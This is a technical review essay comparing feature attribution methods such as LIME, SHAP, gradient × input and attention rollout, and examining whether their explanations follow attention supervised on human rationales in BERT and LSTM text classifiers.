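For example, suppose a classifier reads "dull tedious remake". Either "dull" or "tedious" raises the probability of a negative label by .70, and having both adds nothing. "Remake" is a spurious cue that always adds .20. In the table, occlusion removes one word at a time and records the fall in probability. The LIME scores weight the full text at 1 and divide that weight by four for each missing word.

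| Method | dull | tedious | remake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | .20 |
| LIME | .14 | .14 | .20 |
| SHAP | .35 | .35 | .20 |

Occlusion gives "dull" no credit because "tedious" remains when "dull" is removed. SHAP also includes cases where "tedious" is absent, so it gives each word half of the .70. LIME falls between them because it gives most weight to texts with few words missing. With equal weights, it would match SHAP in this example. If an annotator marked "dull" and "tedious", the plausibility AUC would be 0 for occlusion and LIME and 1 for SHAP. All three scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things about the same function.

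*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see. One is what replaces a missing word. Neely and colleagues used BERT's padding token as the baseline where a method needed one, while Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used the mask token for occlusion. A method can also average over many replacements. To remove "dull" from "utterly dull", it could substitute words drawn from the data in general, or only words that fit after "utterly". SHAP has a version for each approach, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent of each other, which words in a sentence clearly aren't.

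**Attention isn't specific to a label.** SHAP gives words different scores for "positive" and "negative", but a model's attention weights are the same for both labels. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tested this by computing attributions for different labels on the same text and correlating their rankings. The Kendall correlations were close to 1 for raw attention and rollout, but below .05 for several methods that combine attention or activations with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) distinguishes attention, which governs how tokens share information, from Shapley interaction values, which measure what tokens jointly contribute to the output. The two correlated weakly and inconsistently in the sentences it examined.

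BERT splits rare words into pieces, so researchers have to combine the pieces' scores. If a word has three pieces that score .10 each, its score is .30 when they add the pieces and .10 when they average them. Adding would rank the word above a neighbouring one-piece word that scores .20, while averaging would rank it below. LIME can avoid combining scores by removing whole words.

To limit sampling variation between runs, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 samples per text for both LIME and SHAP. Neely and colleagues used the same number for LIME. Gradient × input and integrated gradients have no sampling variation if the baseline is fixed.

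**Preferences for certain positions.** Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas. No position predicted the label, so the highest-scoring token should have fallen equally often in each position. For BERT on the full stops and commas, the distance from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .53 for plain gradients and .11 for integrated gradients. A model trained on random labels may happen to react more to some positions than others, but they applied both methods to the same models, so at least part of the difference must come from the methods.

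Kamp and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which attribution methods favoured different kinds of words, such as nouns or determiners, but often selected words from the same phrase. If one method ranks "utterly" highest in the phrase "utterly dull" and another ranks "dull" highest, a word-by-word comparison counts a disagreement, although a reader would probably see the same explanation.

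Most words in a text have little effect on the label, and attribution methods may order them almost arbitrarily. Suppose two methods agree completely on the top two words of a 20-word text and order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, they agree on the 37 that include a top word and, on average, on half of the remaining 153. The expected Kendall correlation is 37/190 = .19, which is higher than most of the DistilBERT values above. But if the human rationale consists of the top two words, both methods have a perfect AUC.

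Neely and colleagues give a real example, a sentence from SST in which nearly all of their methods highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation between the methods was .01. Comparing only the top k words avoids some of this noise, but the result depends on k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* found that pairs with low or medium agreement agreed better as k increased, which is partly automatic because any two methods agree completely once k covers the whole text. Methods still disagree about the top words. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* found that on text, methods usually put the same word in the same place for fewer than 10% of the top k positions.

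### Does a low correlation mean that a method is wrong?

Jain and Wallace treated weak correlations with other methods as evidence against attention. Neely and colleagues object that this standard would also count against nearly every method they tested on DistilBERT. They add that a text may have several reasonable rankings of its words, especially when the task involves comparing two sentences. If two words together create a contradiction, it isn't clear which one should rank higher. An earlier version of their work, *Order in the Court* (2021), concludes that rank correlation is not an objective evaluation unless researchers know the true ranking.

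This objection seems right, though limited. "Dull tedious remake" shows that two methods can rank words in opposite orders without either making an error. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have.

Even so, some methods may be more informative than others. In Neely and colleagues' LSTM, LIME and integrated gradients correlate at .50 on SST despite working in very different ways, while attention correlates with them at .13 and .11. A shared error could produce this pattern, but LIME and integrated gradients are more likely capturing something real about the LSTM's function that attention misses. Kamp and colleagues also found some evidence against methods that disagree with the rest. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the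 method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods also spread its preferences least evenly across positions. The same was true of preferences between token types in four of the six.

Neely and colleagues recommend checking whether explanations match human intuition for the intended use, but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness. If the model relied mainly on the word "remake", people would still prefer an attribution that highlighted "dull", so the check would favour the less faithful method.

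### Human rationales vary too

The human rationale is also an uncertain target. In the first section's example, "the plot is utterly dull", attention ranked "dull" first, then "utterly" and "plot". The gradient scores ranked "plot" first, then "dull" and "utterly". Three annotators could reasonably mark different words, and the AUC would change with them:

| Marked words | AUC of attention | AUC of gradient scores |
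|---|---|---|
| utterly, dull | 1.00 | .67 |
| dull | 1.00 | .75 |
| plot, dull | .83 | 1.00 |
| All words marked by anyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention matches the first two annotators better, and the gradient scores match the third better. The two methods tie when compared against the union of the annotators' marks.

Real annotators disagree about this much in some tasks. Researchers often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of .49 for the rationales in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social-media posts with three annotators each, and .62 for HateBRXplain, a dataset of Portuguese comments with two expert annotators. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a similar figure for HateXplain (.46) and a much higher one for SST (.84).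 Sentiment words are often easier to identify, but the SST annotators were also checking rationales written by a language model. Seeing the same suggestions probably made them agree more than if they had marked the words themselves.

How researchers combine the annotators' marks also affects the scores. Muscato and colleagues trained attention on rationales combined in different ways. With one training method on the Portuguese data, token F1 was .745 for rationales based on a majority of the annotators and .556 for the union of all their marks. On HateXplain the difference was smaller, .651 against .612. The study used one random seed, so some of these differences may be noise, but the Portuguese one is large.

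Even an annotator who marks relevant words may leave out others. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, of which the annotator marked only one. The marked words were enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack, but removing them changed the prediction by only .001 because the other attack was still there. An attribution that correctly credited both attacks would have a lower AUC for including the one the annotator missed.

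In another of their examples, the task was to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the annotator did not mark the album's title. The marked words alone were nearly useless to the model. Rationales can also be incomplete by design. In the full-length film reviews that Carton and colleagues studied, annotators were not told to mark all the evidence, and they marked only 11.3% of the words. Nobody marked reasons for the labels in SST, so Carton and colleagues used a heuristic to derive rationales from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

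Carton and colleagues found that human rationales were often not enough for a model to reproduce its prediction. In five of their six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. Rationales also had more redundancy in the three classification tasks than in the tasks that compare a text with a question or claim.

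*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) makes a similar point about explanations that people write as sentences. One example can have many valid explanations, so similarity to a single one is a poor measure of quality. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect a perfectly faithful attribution to reach an AUC of 1, even for a model that uses only sensible words.

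### Comparing each method with itself

These problems make it hard to interpret a single score, or to compare the scores of two methods. But many of them affect a method in much the same way before and after attention supervision. If LIME loses AUC because annotators marked only one of two attacks, it will generally lose AUC for that reason on both the supervised and the unsupervised model. Measuring the change in each method's own AUC, as in the test described in the first section, therefore removes much of the problem, provided that the method's settings, the test texts and the rationales stay the same. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, each the average of five training runs:

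| | Unsupervised | Supervised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .60 | .92 | +.32 |
| LIME | .76 | .77 | +.01 |
| Integrated gradients | .58 | .65 | +.07 |

LIME's AUC was already .76 before supervision and hardly changed, while that of integrated gradients rose noticeably. LIME's AUC is still the higher of the two after supervision, so if we looked only at the supervised models, we might wrongly conclude that LIME had followed attention more closely. The correlation between methods could also mislead us, because if attention changes and LIME doesn't, their correlation may rise or fall depending on where each started.

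Carton and colleagues apply a similar principle to sufficiency by comparing each score with the same model's result on an empty text. They do this because one of their models predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, which made an empty rationale appear almost perfectly sufficient for that label.

The change also has to be larger than the normal variation between training runs. Suppose AUC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of .02. With five runs per condition, the standard error of the change is √(.02²/5 + .02²/5), or about .013. LIME's gain of .01 could then easily be chance, while the gain of .07 for integrated gradients probably isn't.

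How much attributions vary between seeds depends on the model and task. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared speech classifiers that differed only in their seed, and found agreement scores mostly below .6 when the methods scored short stretches of sound separately. LIME's agreement was usually barely above that of randomly shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues found LIME the most consistent method across ten seeds when they trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, to recognise statements about causes. However, they compared only which of three sentences contained the highest-scoring token, which is a much easier test. A study of attention supervision therefore needs its own repeated runs, such as those of Ferreira and colleagues.

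Comparing a method with itself still leaves some problems. A method that starts with an AUC of .95 has little room to improve. Supervision could also push a model's predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which can flatten its gradients and change the gradient scores even if the model depends on the same words. And the rationales used for training usually come from the same annotators as those used for testing. If they tend to mark only the first insult in a comment, supervision can train the model to attend to first insults, and its AUC will rise on test comments marked the same way.

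## Do LIME attributions follow supervised attention?

The earliest published comparison seems to be a by-product of *HateXplain*, a hate-speech dataset. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers with and without attention supervision, then scored both attention and LIME against human rationales.

The dataset was built from 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the 919 posts that received three different labels were left out. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three annotators marked the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average, and posts in the dataset average 23 tokens. Of the words marked by either of two annotators, 54% were marked by both, compared with 36% for random choices of five words.

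Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' zeros and ones for each word, then apply softmax to get the target attention. Suppose one annotator of "the plot is utterly dull" marks "utterly" and "dull", another marks only "dull", and a third marks "plot" and "dull". The averages are (0, ⅓, 0, ⅓, 1), which softmax turns into (.13, .19, .13, .19, .36). This is rather flat, so they first divide the averages by a number called the temperature, which they tuned on validation data. A temperature of .2 would give (.01, .03, .01, .03, .92). Normal posts have no rationale, so their target is equal attention on every word.

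One classifier is a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer, and the other is the smaller standard BERT. In BERT, they supervised attention from the classification token in the final layer, trying 1, 6 and all 12 heads. Their attention loss is cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a constant, so it trains the model the same way. They chose the settings by classification performance, including a λ of 100, the largest of the six values they tried.

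For attention and LIME alike, they treat the five highest-scoring tokens as the selected words. AUPRC uses the whole ranking instead, and random scores would get roughly .23, the share of words that annotators marked. The table shows each score without supervision, then with it:

| | AUPRC | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | .643 → .841 | .369 → .506 | .278 → .281 | .001 → .039 |
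| LSTM, LIME | .650 → .685 | .386 → .407 | .308 → .343 | −.075 → −.075 |
| BERT, attention | .778 → .626 | .497 → .411 | .447 → .424 | .057 → .160 |
| BERT, LIME | .747 → .722 | .468 → .452 | .436 → .500 | .008 → .004 |

In the LSTM, attention and LIME matched the rationales about equally well before supervision. With supervision, attention's AUPRC rose by .198 and LIME's by only .035. The five words with the most attention also became much more like the annotators' choices, but attention's comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's probability when those words are removed, barely changed, from .278 to .281. We would expect this if supervision mostly changed where attention fell and not which words the LSTM used.

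BERT's attention matched the rationales less well with supervision than without it. Attention's AUPRC fell by .152, while LIME's fell by only .025. The BERT results therefore can't show whether LIME follows attention when attention moves toward the rationales.

In both models, LIME's AUPRC changed in the same direction as attention's and by about a sixth as much. This could mean that LIME follows attention weakly, but two models are too few to rule out coincidence.

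### Why did BERT's attention become less plausible?

Mathew and colleagues note the drop in plausibility but don't explain it. The drop is more puzzling because they also report that increasing λ improved the plausibility of attention in both supervised models. With λ at .001, the attention loss should hardly matter, so BERT's attention should score close to the unsupervised .778. If plausibility rose with λ from there, it shouldn't have ended up at .626.

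One possible explanation is that the two attention scores aren't quite comparable. Mathew and colleagues don't report how many heads they supervised in the final BERT, or how they combined the 12 heads into one score per word. If they supervised only some heads but averaged over all of them, the other heads could have moved away from the rationale and lowered the average. The flat target for normal posts is a less likely cause, since the LSTM had the same target and its attention improved.

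BERT's final layer can do better than this. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues supervised the average of the final layer's heads on the same dataset and reached an AUPRC of .752. This is still below the .778 that Mathew and colleagues report for unsupervised attention, which is another reason to suspect that the scoring differs.

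### How much can a change of .03 show?

Mathew and colleagues report one value per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. About 1,140 of their test posts should be hateful or offensive, so the choice of test posts probably adds little noise. Variation in LIME's AUPRC between training runs is a larger source of uncertainty.

Without that figure, we can't tell a LIME gain of .035 from no gain at all. But even with single runs, it's unlikely that LIME fully followed the LSTM's attention. It would then have gained about .20, and chance would have had to remove more than .16 of that.

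The rise in LIME's comprehensiveness on BERT, from .436 to .500, is harder to attribute to chance. Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own supervised BERT on this dataset with five seeds, and the comprehensiveness of its attention had a standard deviation of .019. If LIME's comprehensiveness varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × .019 = .027, and the rise of .064 is 2.4 times that. So supervision may have changed how BERT responds to the words that LIME ranks highest, even though those words matched the rationales slightly less well after supervision.

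The rise in comprehensiveness still doesn't show that BERT relied more on those words relative to the rest of the post. Comprehensiveness is an absolute fall in probability, so it tends to be larger when the starting probability is higher. If removing five words halves the probability, comprehensiveness is .40 for a model that starts at .80 and .45 for one that starts at .90.

Comparing attention with LIME on the same BERT avoids part of this problem, because both start from the same probabilities. Before supervision, removing attention's top five words lowered the probability about as much as removing LIME's (.447 and .436). After supervision, removing attention's top words lowered it less than removing LIME's (.424 and .500). Attention's sufficiency also worsened from .057 to .160, while LIME's hardly changed. If these single runs are representative, supervision made BERT's attention a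 worse guide to the words that affected its predictions, while LIME remained a good one.

Mathew and colleagues also measured how well BERT separated toxic from normal posts that mentioned each of ten communities, such as Jewish people and women. A combined AUC over the ten rose from .762 to .807 with attention supervision. If that gain is real, supervision changed the model's input–output function, at least for these posts, and LIME could have detected the change. But in Eilertsen and colleagues' experiments, the same metric stayed between .711 and .722 however strongly they supervised attention.

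### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues' method, Supervised Rational Attention, supervises only head 7 in layer 8 of BERT. They number the layers from 0 to 11, so three more layers follow layer 8. The target is 1 for each word that at least half of the annotators marked and 0 for the others, and the loss is the mean squared error between target and attention. Because attention sums to one, the loss can't reach zero when the rationale has more than one word, but it is lowest when the marked words share all of the attention equally. They apply the loss only to hateful and offensive posts.

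They varied the weight of the attention loss, which they call α. Macro F1 is the F1 score for the predicted labels, averaged over the three classes:

| α | Macro F1 | Token F1 of attention | IoU F1 of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .671 | .122 | .019 |
| .05 | .670 | .540 | .397 |
| 1 | .685 | .619 | .503 |
| 10 | .683 | .648 | .537 |
| 100 | .694 | .678 | .572 |

Most of the improvement in attention comes when α rises from 0 to .05, which doesn't change macro F1. At α = 10, macro F1 has a standard deviation of .010 between seeds, so the small rises further down the table could easily be noise.

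The choice of head hardly matters either. When Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn, IoU F1 stayed between .528 and .551. Supervising the average of a layer's heads gave between .523 and .541 for every layer from 6 to 11. Almost any head in the upper half of BERT can apparently learn to match the rationales equally well, with about the same accuracy. This fits the account of mixing in the second section, where attention can shift with little effect on the prediction. The classifier can also use its 143 other heads to pass on information about words to which the supervised head gives little weight.

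Two examples show that such attention can be only loosely tied to the label. In one, a friendly post contains a reclaimed slur, and the supervised model correctly labels it as normal. The supervised head puts 99% of its attention on the slur, though the slur is hardly what makes the post normal. The attention loss skips normal posts, so training did not push the head to behave differently on them. It may have learned to find the words that an annotator would mark if the post were hateful.

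The other example is a hateful post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. The model gave "hate speech" a probability of 7% without supervision and 39% with it, although "offensive" was the most likely label both times. The two models therefore don't compute the same function, and LIME's attributions could differ between them. But two unsupervised models trained with different seeds might also differ on a single post.

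Eilertsen and colleagues claim that their method gives explanations that are more faithful and closer to human ones, but their results only partly support the claim about faithfulness. At α = 10, the supervised attention has better sufficiency than ordinary BERT attention (−.013 against .057) but worse comprehensiveness (.417 against .447). The negative sufficiency means that the selected words alone give a slightly higher probability than the full post.

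They took the figures for ordinary BERT from Mathew and colleagues, who ran it once. If ordinary BERT's scores vary between runs as much as their own results do, the difference in comprehensiveness is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The difference in sufficiency is over five standard errors and almost certainly isn't due to random seeds alone.

However, the two groups may have selected different numbers of tokens. Mathew and colleagues removed five. Eilertsen and colleagues report a token precision of .937 and a recall of .579, which suggests that their method selects about 60% as many tokens as the annotators marked, or three to four per post. Removing fewer tokens usually lowers the probability less, so their comprehensiveness of .417 might be higher with five tokens. But their good sufficiency is more impressive if it comes from fewer tokens.

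Still, sufficiency can improve without any change in how the model uses the words in a post. Many rationales contain slurs or insults. In *HateXplain*, the three most common content words in the offensive rationales appear in 47% of all offensive posts. A classifier that sees only such words will probably predict a toxic label with high confidence, whether or not its attention was supervised. Moving attention onto these words would then improve its sufficiency. Scoring the same words on the unsupervised model would test this, but Eilertsen and colleagues don't report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for their own model with α = 0.

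Other scores are also a reason for caution in comparing the two studies. Unsupervised BERT attention has a token F1 of .497 in Mathew and colleagues' table and .122 in Eilertsen and colleagues' supplement, though both groups started from the same pre-trained model. Different choices of layer and head probably explain some of the gap. In Eilertsen and colleagues' main table, supervised attention has over four times the IoU F1 of ordinary BERT attention (.539 against .130) but a slightly lower AUPRC (.753 against .778). Two attributions can rank words similarly and still have very different IoU F1 scores if researchers select words from the rankings in different ways.

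Eilertsen and colleagues used LIME and SHAP results only for the baselines and did not apply either method to their supervised model, in the main experiments or the supplement. Muscato and colleagues later re-implemented the supervised-attention method but also scored only attention. These experiments can't show whether other attributions follow supervised attention.

### How plausible was LIME already?

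Eilertsen and colleagues' experiments in Portuguese do show how well LIME and SHAP can match human rationales with no rationale training. They used HateBRXplain and BERTimbau, a BERT model for Portuguese, and compared their supervised attention with earlier results for the same model without supervision:

| BERTimbau | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, LIME | .670 | .909 | .024 |
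| Unsupervised, SHAP | .683 | .846 | .022 |
| Supervised, attention | .745 | .454 | −.036 |

The same attention head had a token F1 of zero before supervision. In one Portuguese example, the unsupervised model put .63 of its attention on the classification token, which isn't a word. Supervision therefore looks like an enormous improvement over the same head's unsupervised attention, but a modest one over LIME or SHAP on an ordinary model.

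LIME already selects mostly rationale words here, so training attention on the rationales will probably bring it closer to LIME even if LIME's attributions don't change. This overlap depends partly on the task, because offensive comments often contain obvious insults that both people and classifiers detect.

The comprehensiveness scores are consistent with Mathew and colleagues' BERT results. Removing the words selected by supervised attention lowered the probability by .454, about half as much as removing LIME's selection from the unsupervised model. Part of this gap could come from removing fewer words. The supervised score also varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation .114), but even two standard deviations above the average, it would be only .68.

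### Other experiments with LIME

Tchuente Mondjo (2026), in *Bi-Attention HateXplain*, changed how the LSTM from *HateXplain* computes attention. In the original, each word's attention weight comes from its hidden state by matrix multiplication. The new model uses a second bidirectional recurrent layer, so the weights of neighbouring words can influence each other. Both models have supervised attention with λ = 100:

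| Supervised model | AUPRC of attention | AUPRC of LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | .841 | .685 |
| New attention layer | .823 | .738 |

LIME's plausibility rose by .053 while attention's fell by .018. Tchuente Mondjo concludes that LIME's explanations became more convincing to people. The result suggests that LIME's plausibility can change for reasons other than how well attention matches the rationale. The new model also combines the weighted hidden states by taking their maximum instead of their sum, and this alone could change which words it uses. There is no version of the new model without supervision, so we can't tell what supervision contributed. Without repeated runs, we also can't tell how large a difference chance could produce.

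In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on rationales through four attributions in turn: attention, LIME, integrated gradients and gradient × input. They report a Kendall correlation of about .45 between attention and gradient × input, but correlations near zero or below between LIME and the other methods. They don't give explanation scores for the classifier without rationale training, so we can't tell whether the training changed how well the methods agree. As the third section showed, LIME and attention correlate weakly in ordinary models too.

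Qureshi and colleagues' version of LIME may also be unusually noisy, and random noise pushes correlations toward zero. To save time, they used 128 samples per text, while the earlier work discussed in the third section used 1,000. LIME's token F1 on HateXplain was only about .2 even for the model they trained through LIME, while Mathew and colleagues got .468 for an unsupervised BERT. The two studies used different models and combined the annotators' marks differently, but it would be surprising if training through LIME made its attributions so much less plausible. Qureshi and colleagues instead attribute the low correlations to LIME scoring whole words while the other methods score pieces of words.

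Training on rationales can make LIME explanations more plausible even without supervising attention. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) add a loss term that rewards the model for scoring the correct label higher when given only the rationale words than when given only random words from the same text. They keep attributions out of the loss to avoid teaching the model "how to tweak the explainer". Across several models and datasets, they report clearly more plausible explanations from standard methods, including LIME, usually with little drop in accuracy.

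This makes it less likely that LIME's scores barely changed in *HateXplain* because LIME is insensitive to rationale training in general. Resck and colleagues train the model on texts with words missing, and LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on such texts. Their loss therefore acts on the kind of output LIME measures, whereas an attention loss acts on attention weights, which LIME does not use.

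## Do gradient-based attributions follow supervised attention?

Mathew and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so chance could explain the small changes in LIME's scores. Ferreira and colleagues trained 15 models with attention supervision and 15 without it, enough to detect changes of one or two AUC points. They also scored both groups with gradient × input.

Their classifier is BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a RoBERTa model adapted for long texts. They trained it on 6,920 SST sentences, using the rationales that Carton and colleagues' heuristic derives from sentiment ratings of phrases. They then tested it on three sets of texts:

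- 872 other SST sentences.
- Yelp-50, a set of 50 short reviews of businesses. A language model, Llama 3, drafted the rationales and the researchers corrected them.
- Movies, a set of 399 full-length film reviews with an average of 786 tokens.

Besides top-layer attention and gradient × input, they used rollout, ALTI and DecompX, which the second section introduced. Their version of rollout averages each layer's attention table with one in which every position attends only to itself, then multiplies the resulting tables together. The averaging represents the part of each vector that passes to the next layer unchanged. ALTI also takes into account the vectors that attention averages, so a position with a large attention weight still scores low if its vector contributes little. DecompX adds the feed-forward steps between attention layers, which ALTI leaves out. One version of DecompX stops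 at the classification token's final vector, and the other continues through the last step, the classifier head, to the label.

The table shows the average plausibility AUC on a percentage scale, first without attention supervision and then with it:

| | SST | Yelp-50 | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (guided) | 35.6 → 78.6 | 51.9 → 69.7 | 70.0 → 74.6 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 → 50.6 | 51.5 → 50.7 | 58.1 → 58.1 |
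| Rollout | 27.9 → 27.9 | 37.1 → 36.4 | 49.6 → 49.1 |
| ALTI | 59.0 → 64.5 | 66.2 → 67.4 | – |
| DecompX, without head | 57.5 → 57.8 | 60.3 → 59.3 | – |
| DecompX, with head | 58.5 → 58.4 | 59.5 → 59.1 | – |

ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory to run on the long film reviews. Average precision and recall among the top k words give similar results.

On SST, supervision raised attention's agreement with human rationales by 43 points, while the agreement of gradient × input fell by 0.1. The standard deviation of gradient × input between seeds was 1.5 without supervision and 1.8 with it, so the standard error of its change is about 0.6 points. A true rise of more than about one point, which is under 3% of attention's gain, is therefore unlikely. On Yelp-50, the agreement of gradient × input fell slightly, by 1.7 standard errors.

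### How sensitive is gradient × input here?

Gradient × input is the only function-only method of the six, so its result is especially relevant. But before attention was supervised, it scored at chance (50) on SST and Yelp-50. The unsupervised models have a macro F1 of about 93 on the SST sentences, so they must react to words that convey sentiment, and the SST rationales come from sentiment ratings. An attribution that tracked those reactions well should have scored above 50 on SST.

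One reason may be how Ferreira and colleagues turned the gradients into word scores. For each word, they multiplied each coordinate by its gradient, added up the products, and took the absolute value. If the products were .6 and −.5 for "dull" and .2 and .1 for "plot", "dull" would score only .1 and "plot" .3, although the output is more sensitive to each coordinate of "dull". With hundreds of coordinates, such cancellation could add a lot of noise.

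The gradient × input score is also hard to raise. When Ferreira and colleagues included gradient × input itself in the training loss, its AUC on SST rose only from 50.7 to 53.8. Doing the same with rollout raised its AUC from 27.9 to 28.7. Stricter training, covered in the next section, did push gradient × input well above chance, so the method can reflect a large change, but it might not reflect a modest one.

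DecompX makes the result more convincing. With the classifier head included, its AUC changed by only 0.1 on SST. DecompX isn't function-only, but this version follows the whole computation from the words to the label. On unsupervised models, ALTI and the two versions of DecompX did best on normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradient × input and DecompX have different weaknesses, so it would be a coincidence if both missed a large shift toward the rationales.

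The rank correlations described in the first section, which can detect changes that AUC misses, support the same conclusion. For every method except attention, scores from a supervised and an unsupervised model correlated about as well as scores from two unsupervised models, both on SST and on the out-of-domain reviews. Supervision is therefore unlikely to have greatly reordered these methods' scores, though the check is weak for any method whose scores already vary a lot between seeds.

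### Why did ALTI rise when rollout didn't?

Rollout includes the top layer, so it may seem odd that a 43-point change there had no effect on it. The explanation is probably in the way rollout combines the layers. Suppose that, below the top layer, each position keeps a share s of its own word, and the rest is a blend of all the words that is the same at every position. If mⱼ is word j's part of the blend and aⱼ its attention in the top layer, then its score is roughly

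s · aⱼ + (1 − s) · mⱼ

Rollout assumes that half of each vector passes through each layer unchanged, so after 11 layers (½)¹¹, or about 0.0005, of the original word remains. The true share, s, is a little higher because positions also attend to themselves, but it is still so small that the blend determines the ranking.

Suppose "plot" makes up .25 of the blend and "dull" .20. Supervision lowers attention to "plot" from .30 to .10 and raises attention to "dull" from .10 to .50. If s is .001, "plot" scores about .25 and "dull" about .20 both before and after supervision. If s is .3, "plot" falls from .265 to .205 and "dull" rises from .17 to .29, overtaking it. Rollout's unchanged AUC is therefore weak evidence about the model, because rollout would barely change even if the top layer's attention changed a lot.

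ALTI estimates how much of each vector passes through a layer, whereas rollout assumes half. Brunner and colleagues found that a word usually remained the largest contributor to its own hidden state in BERT, so ALTI's s may well be much larger than rollout's. ALTI's calculation also includes the supervised weights, so its AUC could rise simply because the top layer now gives more weight to positions that hold rationale words.

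ALTI's rise on SST is 5.8 standard errors, so it isn't chance. But its rise on Yelp-50 was only 1.6 standard errors, and DecompX barely changed, even though it also includes the top layer and covers more of the network. This suggests that most of ALTI's gain comes from including the supervised layer, not from a change in how the model uses words. One could test this by computing ALTI on a supervised model after replacing its top layer's weights with those of an unsupervised model.

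The learning rate may also have contributed. Ferreira and colleagues tuned it separately for each kind of training and chose 0.00003 for the unsupervised models and 0.00002 for the supervised ones. In the models they guided through gradient × input, which also used the lower rate, ALTI had an AUC of 61.7. This score is about halfway between ALTI's scores in the other two groups, though it varied a lot between seeds.

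### Changes in the top layer only

Ferreira and colleagues also measured the plausibility of attention and DecompX explanations at each layer. Attention supervision changed plausibility only in the top layer. The loss could have affected lower layers too, since training updates the whole network and the top layer computes its attention from the lower layers' hidden states. Changing the top layer was apparently enough to lower the loss, as the second section's account of mixing would suggest.

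Supervision also seemed to help classification slightly on unfamiliar texts. Average macro F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies, from 94.4 to 95.1 on a larger set of Yelp reviews and from 91.2 to 91.9 on IMDB, but stayed at about 94.3 on the SST test set. Much of the improvement came because fewer runs generalised badly. On Movies, for instance, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4.

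Ferreira and colleagues argue that training lowered the attention loss by changing the top layer while leaving the features that the classifier uses mostly unchanged. They call this "hacking" the loss, and they reject the explanation that the supervised models did better on unfamiliar reviews because they relied more on the words in human rationales.

Their data support the first half of that claim very well. The second half depends on how well the other attributions measure reliance, because the researchers did not test how supervised models' predictions change when rationale words are removed. The differences in F1 also suggest that supervision changed the models' input–output function somewhat, but this didn't noticeably bring gradient × input or DecompX closer to the rationales.

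Ferreira and colleagues studied one task, sentiment analysis, and one pre-trained model. They think results are unlikely to differ on other tasks because the study's questions concern the training method itself. That's plausible for the basic mechanism, but the size of the effect could depend on the task, the number of layers supervised and how well the attributions already match the rationales without supervision.

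### A test on stance detection

*Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection* (Jayaram and Allaway, 2021) reports a test that differs in all of these respects. Its BERT classifier reads a comment from *The New York Times* and decides whether the comment supports, opposes or is neutral on a given topic. The attention loss uses attention averaged over all layers and heads, and counts what a word receives from every token, not just the classification token. Changing only the top layer would therefore have much less effect on the loss.

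Crowd workers marked the important words in 519 training comments. Because so few comments had rationales, Jayaram and Allaway needed a λ of up to 49,152. They trained three models per condition, with three sizes of training set that all included the 519 annotated comments. They also computed gradient × input, but squared the products before summing them, which avoids the cancellation described above.

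Their measure is the square root of the attention loss, computed first with attention and then with gradient × input in its place. Lower values mean a closer match with the annotators. Each cell shows the value without supervision and then with it:

| Training comments | Attention, new topics | Gradient × input, new topics | Attention, rare topics | Gradient × input, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
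| 13,438 | .833 → .805 | .910 → .948 | .972 → .924 | 1.038 → 1.067 |
| 3,801 | .827 → .803 | .894 → .876 | .967 → .919 | 1.058 → 1.051 |
| 1,788 | .831 → .805 | .877 → .917 | .977 → .933 | 1.042 → 1.039 |

"New" topics don't appear in the training data, and "rare" ones appear only a few times. Attention moved toward the annotators' choices in all six comparisons, by 3 to 5%. Gradient × input moved closer in three and further away in the other three. Its only improvement that Jayaram and Allaway mark as statistically significant is on new topics with 3,801 comments.

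They suggest that supervision may hurt when too small a share of the training comments has rationales. This would explain why gradient × input got worse with the full training set, where the share was 3.9%. It doesn't explain the smallest set, which had the largest share (29%) and the largest increase in the table, from .877 to .917. With only about 40 annotated test comments and three seeds, noise seems at least as likely an explanation.

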